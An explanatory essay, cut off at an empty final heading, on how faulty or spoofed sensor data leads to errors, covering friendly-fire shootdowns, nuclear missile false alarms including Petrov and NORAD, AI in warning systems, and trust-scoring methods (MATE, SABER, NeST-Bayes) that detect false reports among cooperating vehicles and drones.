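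The Canadian team also doubted Iran's account of how the error arose. Iran said the launcher had been on standby or inactive for over an hour, which the Government of Canada found hard to reconcile with Iran's repeated statements that its air defences were on high alert. Iran also didn't explain why a short move would have misaligned the radar, when such systems don't usually need recalibrating afterwards.

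These objections seem well founded, but they don't establish what happened instead. The Canadian analysis relied partly on intelligence, and only Iran has full access to the evidence, the witnesses and the people responsible. The misalignment plausibly explains the operator's mistake, but not why the unit fired without approval or why Iran kept its airspace open to airliners while its air defences expected an attack.

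### A warship that didn't know its IFF was failing

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s from the Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

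The jets were returning to the carrier after Yemen's Houthis attacked with drones and anti-ship missiles. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on the ship's displays as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the published accounts of the investigation don't make clear how far software contributed to the "unknown" label. The crew took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and the commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, decided to fire.

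The Navy's investigation, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that the ship's IFF had been failing on and off. It sometimes displayed old replies, failed to display replies in one encrypted mode, or failed to match them to tracks shared between the ships. Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft exchange their positions, had deteriorated over several weeks and was down that evening from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems.

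The watch team did not know that the IFF was faulty, because nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command. When the jets did not show up as friendly, the team accepted the reading, although the problem may have been in the ship's own equipment. The investigation blames an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, along with distractions.

A broken receiver makes friends and enemies look equally silent, so silence then proves nothing. Even a suspicion of a fault should greatly reduce the weight that a crew gives it. With 5% of queries to friendly aircraft going unanswered, as in the earlier example, the figures are:

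| Chance that the ship's own IFF is broken | How many times likelier silence is from an enemy than from a friend |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 10% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 |

Software could estimate this chance by checking aircraft whose identity the crew already knows. If each aircraft normally fails to reply only 5% of the time, the chance of five in a row failing by coincidence is about one in three million. A fault in the ship's equipment would be a far better explanation. Tesla's software tries to detect similar degradation in cameras, but the task is easier for a ship because it can test its equipment on its own helicopter and the carrier's jets.

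The first sign of trouble came when the strike group's legal officer saw friendly symbols on what the Gettysburg had identified as a cruise missile. Someone also said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. But the ship launched both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch.

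The investigation still held the captain responsible. It found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, that he had a poor grasp of the situation, and that his team failed to help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names only human and organisational causes: too little joint training, forceful backup on the cruiser, and cohesion in the group. These were real problems. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. But the short summary doesn't mention that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft was faulty.

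A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed across the fleet and involved Aegis, the combat system that collects a warship's sensor data and controls its weapons. The Navy said it had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis's deficiencies and had started 15 training initiatives.

### The unexplained losses of 2026

Two incidents in the war between the US and Iran resemble the earlier cases, but the public evidence doesn't yet show what went wrong. On the night of 1 March, US time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

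The shots reportedly came from an allied fighter, but CENTCOM didn't mention one in its statement. Whether a fighter pilot or a ground crew fired matters for explaining the mistake, because they have different sensors, displays and rules for firing. CENTCOM also didn't say whether the F-15Es' transponders were working or whether anyone queried them. The loss of three jets together suggests a single error, since three unrelated misidentifications would be very unlikely.

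On 4 December, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles at commercial ships and US forces. The pilot ejected, and an unmanned boat rescued him. CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. The Pentagon is replacing "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" as its standard term.

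Report's *CENTCOM подтвердило, что американский F-16 был сбит в результате ошибочной атаки* (2026) cites an earlier New York Times story that another US fighter may have mistaken the F-16 for an Iranian missile. That would be the same confusion as in 2003 and 2024, but CENTCOM has not confirmed it. CENTCOM has also not said which aircraft fired or what the crew saw. Its full investigation is still under way, so nobody outside it can tell whether an IFF failure, a software labelling error or a hasty human decision was mainly responsible.

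### Known unknowns

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that military autonomous systems need data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data their developers used. Such data are hard to get in war, because conditions change quickly and an enemy may deliberately supply false data, for example by spoofing. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common problems as missing, poor or false data, and a mismatch between development and use.

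People made the decisions to fire in the air defence cases, but they were working with flawed data or unsuitable procedures. The Patriot battery had an incomplete picture of the traffic around it, the Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system displayed old replies, and, by Iran's account, the Iranian launcher gave false bearings. The Patriot's protocol was also suited to heavy missile attacks, but its crews used it among thousands of friendly flights.

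Holland Michel mainly argues that autonomous systems will fail in ways nobody can predict. He calls such failures "known unknowns", because people know they will happen but not how or when. In a UNIDIR press release (2021), he describes the ways autonomous systems fail as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The air defence cases support "inevitable" better than "unforeseeable". US forces knew from exercises that Mode 4 was unreliable, and the Gettysburg's IFF had failed repeatedly on the same cruise. Nobody could have predicted exactly when these faults would lead to a shootdown, but commanders knew enough to fix them or warn the crews.

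The argument is stronger for systems that learn to recognise targets from examples, because their mistakes can follow no rule that a person would think of. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an algorithm that a company demonstrated in October 2020. It was supposed to tell military from civilian vehicles, but it marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for such an error if tests reveal it, but if an infrared system mistakes a cluster of radiators for people for the first time in combat, they may have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting.

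This makes blame hard to assign. It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a particular failure that no one could have anticipated, yet everyone involved knows that autonomous systems fail and can expect some harm. Spazian and colleagues call this a paradox and leave it unresolved. One reasonable answer is to judge people by how they prepared for failures in general, such as whether they tested the equipment in use, reported known faults and gave the crew a safe way to hold fire. By that standard, not disclosing the Gettysburg's IFF faults was clearly a failure of responsibility, even if nobody could have foreseen the exact result.

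### What weapons policy requires

International rules barely address how good a weapon's data must be. The UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Its members also increasingly agreed that people should control at least the lethal functions, but had not settled what kind of control is enough. These principles set no minimum standard for sensor data and no rule for when a system with doubtful data must hold fire.

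Requiring human control would not by itself have prevented the shootdowns over Kuwait in 2003, Tehran and the Red Sea, because a person already controlled the weapon and relied on the same faulty picture as the software. Holland Michel gives a related example in which a drone, because of spoofing or bad data, reports that an area probably contains no civilians. The soldiers who act on the report may have no time to check it and no sign that it is wrong. As in the airliner cases, human control helps most when the person has an independent source of information, or at least knows that the system's source is unreliable.

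Extra equipment can help, but Spazian and colleagues warn that added redundancy can make a system more complex or lead operators to rely on it too much. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (2026) predicts that AI weapons will share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and hidden faults. It argues for strict testing and governance over a general ban, but calls generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons.

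The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. A system that can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended must stop or ask the operator for further input. The operator's display must give clear feedback on the system's status. The directive doesn't set a figure for how much a sensor may degrade before the weapon must stop.

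The requirement for status feedback most directly addresses what went wrong on the Gettysburg. A prominent notice that IFF replies were missing or out of date would have given the watch team a reason to question the "unknown" label. But the software can display such a notice only if it detects the fault, which again requires testing the IFF against aircraft the crew has identified by other means.

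## Nuclear missile warning: false alarms and the second sensor

A missile warning system has to recognise a large nuclear attack within minutes of the first launch, though no such attack has ever happened. To guard against false alarms, the United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects, a rule called dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that satellites first detect the infrared radiation from a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then pick up the missile itself.

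Radars and infrared satellites both give false alarms, but for different reasons. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and in October 1979 one in Oregon registered a rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile fired from a submarine. Neither object had a burning motor for a satellite to detect. Sunlight can trigger a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo. Sunlight probably caused the best-known false alarm of the Cold War, in a Soviet system, on 26 September 1983.

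### Sunlight over Montana

The Soviet Union watched American missile bases with satellites called Oko. Podvig writes in *Russian Early-Warning System* that their sensors could detect a burning motor against the background of space but not against the Earth. The satellites therefore viewed the bases at a grazing angle, across the edge of the planet. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) add in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the atmosphere also absorbed more of the sunlight reflected from below at this angle.

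Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was almost 32,000 km up, and a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana pointed straight at the sun. Forden and colleagues suggest that high clouds over the base acted as mirrors. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the angles allowed a direct reflection, which is many times brighter. Because the clouds were high, there was also less air to absorb the light.

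They call this explanation a guess, but it fits what the Soviet Union did next. In 1984 it apparently began keeping another satellite over the eastern Atlantic, so that at least one of two viewing angles would always be free of reflections. RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter out such reflections had also failed.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the centre that received the satellite data. The system reported one launch with "high reliability", then four more. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that Petrov had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles. He also doubted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. He couldn't be sure, but he told his superiors that the alarm was false.

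The lack of radar detections was limited evidence against an attack, because the radars couldn't detect a missile until it rose above the horizon. A missile from Montana would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning. For roughly the first 15 minutes, they would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way.

The small number of missiles was immediate evidence of a false alarm only if Petrov was right about American plans. The Soviet leadership also feared a strike on itself and its control centres, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Such an attack might have begun with only a few missiles.

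### Did Petrov prevent a war?

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* credits Petrov with possibly preventing an all-out nuclear war. The article *Stanislav Petrov* reports that Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if told of an attack.

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, disagrees in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2022). The computer automatically sent such alarms up the chain of command, where at least three levels above Petrov's centre would have assessed this one. The Soviet Union also did not plan to launch on warning, meaning before the enemy's missiles landed. Podvig argues that the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command to ready the forces, and would have launched only after nuclear explosions on Soviet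 territory.

Podvig's account is the more convincing on procedure, and it shows that Petrov couldn't have started or stopped a launch by himself. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Accounts also differ on what Petrov did. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, while Podvig and Korducki describe him reporting the alarm as false. A semi-official Russian history places the episode in July, which Podvig thinks may be a mistake.

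### What one alarm proves

Because attacks are so rare, even a very good sensor will produce mostly false alarms. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, and the sensor detects 99% of attacks. Over 100,000 days, it would give about 100 false alarms and one real one. In symbols, the chance that an alarm is real is

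(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

A second sensor with the same error rates can greatly strengthen the evidence of an attack, because each independent alarm multiplies the odds of one by 0.99/0.001, or 990. The odds rise from about 1 to 100,000 to about 1 to 100 after the first alarm, and to almost 10 to 1 after the second. This holds only if the two sensors' false alarms have separate causes.

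| Evidence | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% |
| Two alarms with entirely separate causes of error | 91% |
| Two alarms, if 1% of the first sensor's false alarms also set off the second | 47% |
| Two alarms, if 10% do | 9% |
| Two alarms, if all do | 1% |
| One alarm, while the second sensor works and should see the missiles but doesn't | 0.01% |

Even a small overlap in causes removes much of the benefit, and requiring the alarms to come close together doesn't solve this. If the second alarm must come within the same half hour instead of the same day, a coincidence between independent sensors becomes 48 times less likely, and the 91% rises to 99.8%. But with a 1% overlap, the figure rises only from 47% to about 50%, because a shared cause sets off both sensors at once.

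The result also depends on political tension. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same sensor implies about a 50% chance of attack. Low tension made American officers more sceptical of an alarm in November 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Tension was high when Petrov's alarm came, because Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner only weeks earlier.

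Actual false alarms were more frequent than in the example. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences between American command posts about possible threats to North America, about one every four days. Four alarms in those 18 months were serious enough for a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers. One of the four came from Soviet missiles fired in troop training. A serious alarm would have only about a 0.1% chance of signaling an actual attack, given that rate of serious alarms and the same assumed chance of attack as in the example.

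### Simulated missiles in a live system

In two of those four cases, the sensors worked correctly and the false data came from the computers that received their readings. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado, collected data from all the warning sensors and sent its analysis to three other command posts.

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live system. The National Security Archive describes the cause as test software whose output passed inexplicably into the regular warning display, although newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard.

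Petrov's reasoning would not have helped here, because a good simulation shows the large attack that officers expect. The simulation could include matching satellite and radar detections, so their agreement on NORAD's display would prove little. Officers instead checked the satellites' raw data and contacted the radar sites, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Neither source showed an attack. The simulation had entered the system after the sensors, so it could not affect data taken directly from them.

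Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980.

NORAD afterwards built a separate test centre. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's auditors at the GAO put the cost at $16 million and expected the centre to prevent a repeat.

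### A faulty chip and a message full of zeros

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty chip in a communications unit began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines. The display later showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A display at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles from submarines, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

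NORAD's screens showed nothing unusual, because its data came by a different route. The other command posts also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that detect submarine-launched missiles, and neither showed any launches. Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. Officers also noticed that the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between command posts.

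Yet the alert lasted about 33 minutes, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater say the threat assessment conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. In a reconstruction for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), Podvig calls this explanation far too generous, since officers could have ended the alert much earlier. He thinks they gave the false display too much weight because their checklists had no option for distrusting it.

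On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false numbers returned, and Strategic Air Command again had its crews start their engines. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that a software change made after 3 June should have caught the error but didn't.

The chip may not be the whole explanation. NORAD couldn't make it fail again in tests, and Podvig notes that stray 2s don't explain why a six-second false alarm on 28 May showed 9,000 missiles. NORAD's most useful repair, which didn't depend on finding the right chip, was to change the line checks to a format with no space for a number of missiles. Corrupted digits could then no longer turn a routine check into an attack warning. NORAD also added a display of the data it was sending to the other command posts. Strategic Air Command told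 its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting crews.

Official judgements of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater insist that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, while GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements can both be true, since starting an engine is easy to reverse and an attack would have required many more steps, but Soviet warning systems might have detected the American alert, and a US defence official would not rule out a chain reaction.

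### The price of waiting for radar

Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet land-based missile, and the early American radars about 15. Waiting for radar could therefore use up half the available time. That still left more than the three to seven minutes Brzezinski believed a president would have to decide. Missiles from submarines near the coast left much less time, since one early radar system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of them.

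How much a false alarm matters depends on what a government plans to do with the warning. In 1979 the United States had recently added an option to its war plan to launch its missiles while under attack. William Odom, a White House military adviser, objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack, according to National Security Archive (2019). A government that plans to retaliate only after nuclear explosions, as Podvig says the Soviet Union did, can wait for evidence that is very hard to mistake, but it has to absorb a first strike and keep enough weapons safe to retaliate.

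*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) describes 2011 procedures under which US commanders accept more false reports of smaller missiles aimed at forces abroad in exchange for faster warnings. This tradeoff makes sense when the main response is to take cover. For an attack on North America, the same procedures require unambiguous warning and rely on both infrared and radar. But warnings for forces abroad and for North America use some of the same satellites and ground stations, so a fault there could affect both.

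A second sensor can also fail because of the attack it is supposed to confirm. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the radars and command posts early in an attack. A nuclear explosion high above a radar can blind it without hitting it, as Postol (2022) illustrates for Russian radars. X-rays from the explosion ionise the air at 60 to 80 km, and that layer absorbs the radar signal.

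A dead radar is therefore different evidence from a working radar that detects nothing. Suppose, again for illustration, that a radar breaks down on one day in 100 and that half of all attacks would begin by disabling it. With the earlier figures, a satellite alarm and a dead radar together imply a 33% chance of attack. If the radar is working and should see the missiles but doesn't, the chance is about 0.01%. Operators need a quick way to tell an ordinary breakdown from damage caused by an attack, such as a phone call to the site.

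Russia may now have too few warning satellites to check every radar alarm. Headlines in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* put the number at about three in March 2025 and described the satellites as "not in good shape" that December. If none of them is watching the right area, Russia can't check a false radar alarm against infrared data.

### Artificial intelligence in the warning chain

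Nuclear powers already depend on extensive computerised warning systems, as bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* points out. The dispute over AI is partly about whether it should help interpret the data, which is different from letting it decide to launch.

The case for using AI in a warning centre is that information there is scattered across many screens. Hayes thinks some American centres use staff called "walkers", who go from console to console looking for discrepancies, and he sees them as forerunners of AI support systems. Software could make these comparisons in seconds. In June 1980, it could have immediately flagged that NORAD's messages matched nothing from the sensors, though a simple fixed rule could have done the same.

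Podvig worries that people may not be able to question an AI system's conclusion. In 1980 Strategic Air Command could phone NORAD and learn that there were no launches. If the false display had been an assessment by an AI system that NORAD didn't understand either, the call might not have settled the question. Podvig considers it vital to keep a person in charge, but he thinks this guarantees little when that person follows a checklist based on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute. In his view, the design of the network and the assumptions behind it matter more than whether the software uses AI.

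Training the software would also be difficult. No large nuclear attack has taken place, so developers would have to use simulations and missile tests to teach it what one looks like. They have plenty of real false alarms to train it on, so it might become good at recognising familiar errors, such as sunlight on clouds, while its ability to recognise a real attack remained untested.

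## Vehicles that score the reliability of each other's reports

A car's sensors can't detect what is behind a parked truck, but another car or a roadside sensor may have a clear view. In collaborative perception, cars and roadside sensors share the positions of the objects they detect, so each car can allow for hazards outside its own view. But the car then depends on reports that its own sensors can't confirm. In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack that kept deleting an oncoming vehicle from the data of a car turning left, and the two collided.

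A digital signature doesn't prove that a report is true, and an attacker who has taken over a vehicle can sign with its keys. Researchers have therefore built software that gives each vehicle a trust score based on how well its reports match those of other vehicles. So far, the evidence that this works comes from simulations.

### A score made of two counts

The usual score starts with two counts, α for agreement and β for contradiction, which both begin at 1. Each report that others support adds to α, and each report that they contradict adds to β. The score is

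trust = α / (α + β)

so a new vehicle starts at 0.5. After 8 agreements and 2 contradictions it has 9/12 = 0.75, and after 80 and 20 it has 81/102 = 0.79.

The two counts also define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value from 0 to 1 is as the vehicle's true reliability. The trust score is the curve's mean. The curve narrows as evidence accumulates, with its standard deviation falling from 0.12 after ten reports to 0.04 after a hundred.

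### How MATE turns sightings into trust

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, applied such scores to city junctions. Cars and fixed roadside sensors, which they call agents, track objects by lidar and send the results to a central computer. Each agent also sends its position and the area it can see. The computer merges everything into one list of objects and keeps a trust score for every agent and every object. With each new set of reports, it goes through five steps:

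1. **Let old evidence fade.** The counts move part of the way back to their starting values, because an attacker can take over an agent that has been reliable for hours.
2. **Predict what each agent should see.** In each direction, the farthest lidar echo shows roughly how far the view extends. Many earlier methods assumed a fixed circle, which would penalise an agent for missing a pedestrian behind a bus.
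3. **Score the objects.** An agent that reports an object counts in its favour, and an agent that should see it but doesn't report it counts against it. An agent with no view of that spot has no effect. Each agent's evidence counts in proportion to its own trust score.
4. **Score the agents.** An agent that reported an object gets a mark equal to the object's score, and one that missed it gets 1 minus that score.
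5. **Weight the fusion.** The computer scales each agent's Kalman gain by its trust score. It flags objects with low scores but keeps tracking them, because they remain useful evidence about the agents.

In steps 3 and 4, a mark v between 0 and 1 with a confidence c changes the counts as follows:

α increases by c·v
β increases by c·(1 − v)

For example, four agents each have a trust score of 0.8, from counts of 8 and 2. One of them reports a truck that the other three should see but don't. The truck starts with counts of 1 and 1. The single report raises α to 1.8, and the three omissions raise β to 3.4, so the truck's score falls to 0.35. If the same thing happens in every round, the scores develop like this:

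| | At the start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| The agent that reports it | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Each of the other three | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The three sound agents also lose a little trust, because the software still assigns some probability to the truck being real. The table leaves out the fading of old evidence and the extra weight MATE puts on contradictions. That extra weight makes trust fall faster than it builds.

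Step 5 matters most when an attacker gradually shifts a real object's position instead of inventing an object. In the earlier slow-drift example, a gain of 0.8 let each false reading move the estimate by 3.2 m. If the software multiplied that gain by a trust score of 0.5 for the source, each reading would move the estimate by only 1.6 m.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE on simulated junctions with four agents each. They measured error in the merged picture by combining position errors with penalties for missing and invented objects. In the first test, an attacker planted stationary phantom objects in one agent's data, and MATE removed 94% of the added error. In the second, two of the four agents reported phantoms that moved around, and MATE removed an average of 76% of the added error. In the third, one agent concealed two real objects. This barely affected the merged picture because other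 agents could see them, but the agent's trust score still fell quickly.

The result with half the agents compromised is less impressive than it sounds because the phantoms moved at random. Two agents would rarely have reported the same phantom, and there were usually several agents that didn't see it. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers would be harder to catch. MATE also relies on each agent's account of what it can see, and they did not test false accounts.

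### The same method among drones

*Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) adapts the method to drones that watch the ground with downward-facing cameras. The drones have no central computer, so each one scores its neighbours. They exchange positions and tracks instead of pictures, which takes about 35 kilobits per second, compared with nearly 500 megabits for uncompressed video.

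Without a central computer, a drone may receive the same sighting by two routes and count it twice. The drones therefore combine estimates by covariance intersection, a cautious form of averaging that doesn't assume independent errors. The trust scores set the weights. If three equally precise drones have scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their weights are 45%, 45% and 10%. If the least trusted drone reports a vehicle 10 m from its true position and the other two are accurate, the average is off by 1 m instead of the 3.3 m it would be with equal weights.

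In a test with 25 drones, false objects at first reduced accuracy with or without trust scores. With the scores, the share of reported objects that were real then returned to its level before the attack. In further tests with up to 50 drones, the scores became more accurate as the number of drones increased. They became less accurate as the share of compromised drones rose to 80%, though the merged picture was still better than without them. If a drone's view doesn't overlap with any other drone's, its neighbours can't check its reports, so its score doesn't show whether it can be trusted.

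### How true reports can hide a persistent lie

Liu and colleagues object that a single score per vehicle mixes evidence about unrelated objects. Suppose a vehicle sends 95 true reports and 5 false ones. Its score is high, at 96/102 = 0.94. But if all five false reports concern the same pedestrian, and it has sent no true ones about them, its score for that pedestrian alone would be 1/7 = 0.14. An attacker who falsifies only a few reports can still cause a death by concealing one pedestrian.

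Watching a vehicle for longer doesn't help, because its true reports accumulate along with the false ones. If one report in twenty is false, its overall score approaches 0.95. On a busy street with more objects to report correctly, the score would be even higher.

Penalizing contradictions more heavily helps only a little. When Liu and colleagues quadrupled MATE's penalty for contradictions, it caught 36% of the vehicles that invented an object, up from 11%. But it also flagged 32% of honest vehicles, up from 10%, because honest vehicles make mistakes too.

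Their alternative, SABER, keeps MATE's overall score and adds a closer check of specific pairs of one vehicle and one object. It first finds pairs with repeated errors by keeping a running total that rises with each error and falls with each correct report, but never below zero. Suppose errors normally occur in 5% of reports and SABER is set to detect a rate of 50%. Each error then adds ln(0.50/0.05) = 2.3, and each correct report subtracts ln(0.95/0.50) = 0.64. With an alarm level of 9, four errors in a row trigger the closer check, while four correct reports cancel one error. The running total is a sequence monitor, like those that detect a slow drift in a satellite position. SABER ignores objects that are far from every vehicle, because unintentional errors are most common there.

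A pair that reaches the alarm level gets its own two counts. SABER compares the vehicle's reports only with those of the other vehicles. Each comparison has a weight proportional to |2q − 1|, where q is the probability that the object exists, based on the other vehicles' reports. This value is 0 when q is 0.5, meaning those reports don't settle whether the object exists, and approaches 1 as q nears 0 or 1. The errors that triggered the check also count, so the score can fall immediately. The vehicle's overall trust can't exceed the lowest score among its pairs under examination, however many other objects it reports correctly.

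Liu and colleagues tested SABER on 688 cases from a public set of simulated drives, each with three to five vehicles. One vehicle behaved normally for ten frames, then concealed or invented objects for ten. These are the results for a single object when the vehicles shared lists of detected objects:

| | MATE | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers flagged for concealing an object | 97% | 90% |
| Honest vehicles flagged in the same cases | 15% | 3% |
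| Attackers flagged for inventing an object | 11% | 100% |
| Honest vehicles flagged in the same cases | 10% | 6% |

For invented objects, MATE flagged attackers hardly more often than honest vehicles. A newly invented object has no history that conflicts with it, and the attacker's own reports raise its score. For concealed objects, MATE flagged slightly more attackers but wrongly flagged four times as many honest vehicles. Even before the attacks began, it flagged over 22% of the vehicles, compared with at most 1.5% for SABER.

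SABER did less well when vehicles shared partly processed sensor data instead of lists. Against the stronger of two general attacks, it caught 86% of vehicles that concealed one object and 88% of those that invented one. Against the weaker attack, it caught about half, partly because many of those attempts failed to change the report. A rival method, LUCIA, was better at detecting one attack that altered the data across the whole scene.

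Excluding the suspect's own reports from the comparison was essential. With them included, SABER caught 6% of attackers that concealed an object and none that invented one. With one set of counts per vehicle instead of one per pair, it still caught 69% and 75%, respectively, so separate counts explain only part of the improvement. Some of these losses come from using the same alarm threshold for scores on different scales, but even with adjusted thresholds, the simplified versions flagged more honest vehicles than the full one.

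SABER needs time to detect an attack. It caught about 1% of attacks in which a false object appeared for only five frames, and 27% when the object lasted seven. If vehicles report ten times a second, five frames last half a second, but a false object that appears that briefly might still make a car brake hard in front of other traffic. An attacker can also switch targets before the evidence against any one pair builds up.

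A vehicle can also falsely claim that it has no view of an object. SABER then doesn't count the missing report against it, and Liu and colleagues exclude this tactic from their tests. The tactic does less harm than falsely reporting that the road is clear, but the result is the same if no other vehicle can see the pedestrian.

### Learning to judge robots and objects together

MATE estimates trust in agents and objects together, but it uses hand-written rules to turn each sighting into a mark. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) replaces those rules with a neural network. Pajic co-wrote both papers. The new method, NeST-Bayes, builds a graph of links between robots and objects. The links record whether a robot saw an object, missed one it should have seen, or agreed or disagreed with another robot. The neural network then gives each robot and object a mark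 between 0 and 1, which the software adds to the same two counts as before.

The network has the advantage of being able to use indirect evidence. Suppose two robots confirm each other's sightings, but several others contradict them about the same objects. Counting agreements would raise both robots' scores for supporting each other, but a trained network can learn to discount such agreement.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 simulated scenarios and compared it with MATE and with trusting every robot. The first figure in each cell is the share of trusted robots that were honest, and the second is the share of honest robots that the method trusted.

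| Behaviour of the compromised robots | Trusting everyone | MATE | NeST-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, conspicuous lies | 85% / 100% | 94% / 81% | 99% / 94% |
| Lies chosen to match what neighbours report | 85% / 100% | 84% / 83% | 87% / 93% |
| 40 to 50% of robots compromised | 62% / 100% | 59% / 59% | 89% / 86% |

When robots chose their false reports cautiously, none of the trust methods identified those robots well. NeST-Bayes still raised the share of accepted objects that were real from 88% to 97%, and MATE raised it to 96%. A method can reject a false object without knowing which robots are generally unreliable, and whether the object is real matters more to a vehicle deciding whether to brake or drive on.

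The last row shows a big improvement, although the scoring exaggerates MATE's weakness by giving a method zero whenever it trusts no robot. This test was harder than MATE's own test with half the agents compromised, because compromised robots could support the same phantoms. The network was trained with at most 30% of robots compromised, so it also handled conditions outside its training.

However, it had trained on the same general kinds of false reports used in the tests, so an attacker who invents a different kind might do better. The tests also assumed that robots report their own positions truthfully and that the software can usually tell when two robots are describing the same object. In a more realistic simulated warehouse with five robots, two of them compromised, 92.5% of the robots that NeST-Bayes trusted were honest.

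### Dempster-Shafer theory and Zadeh's example

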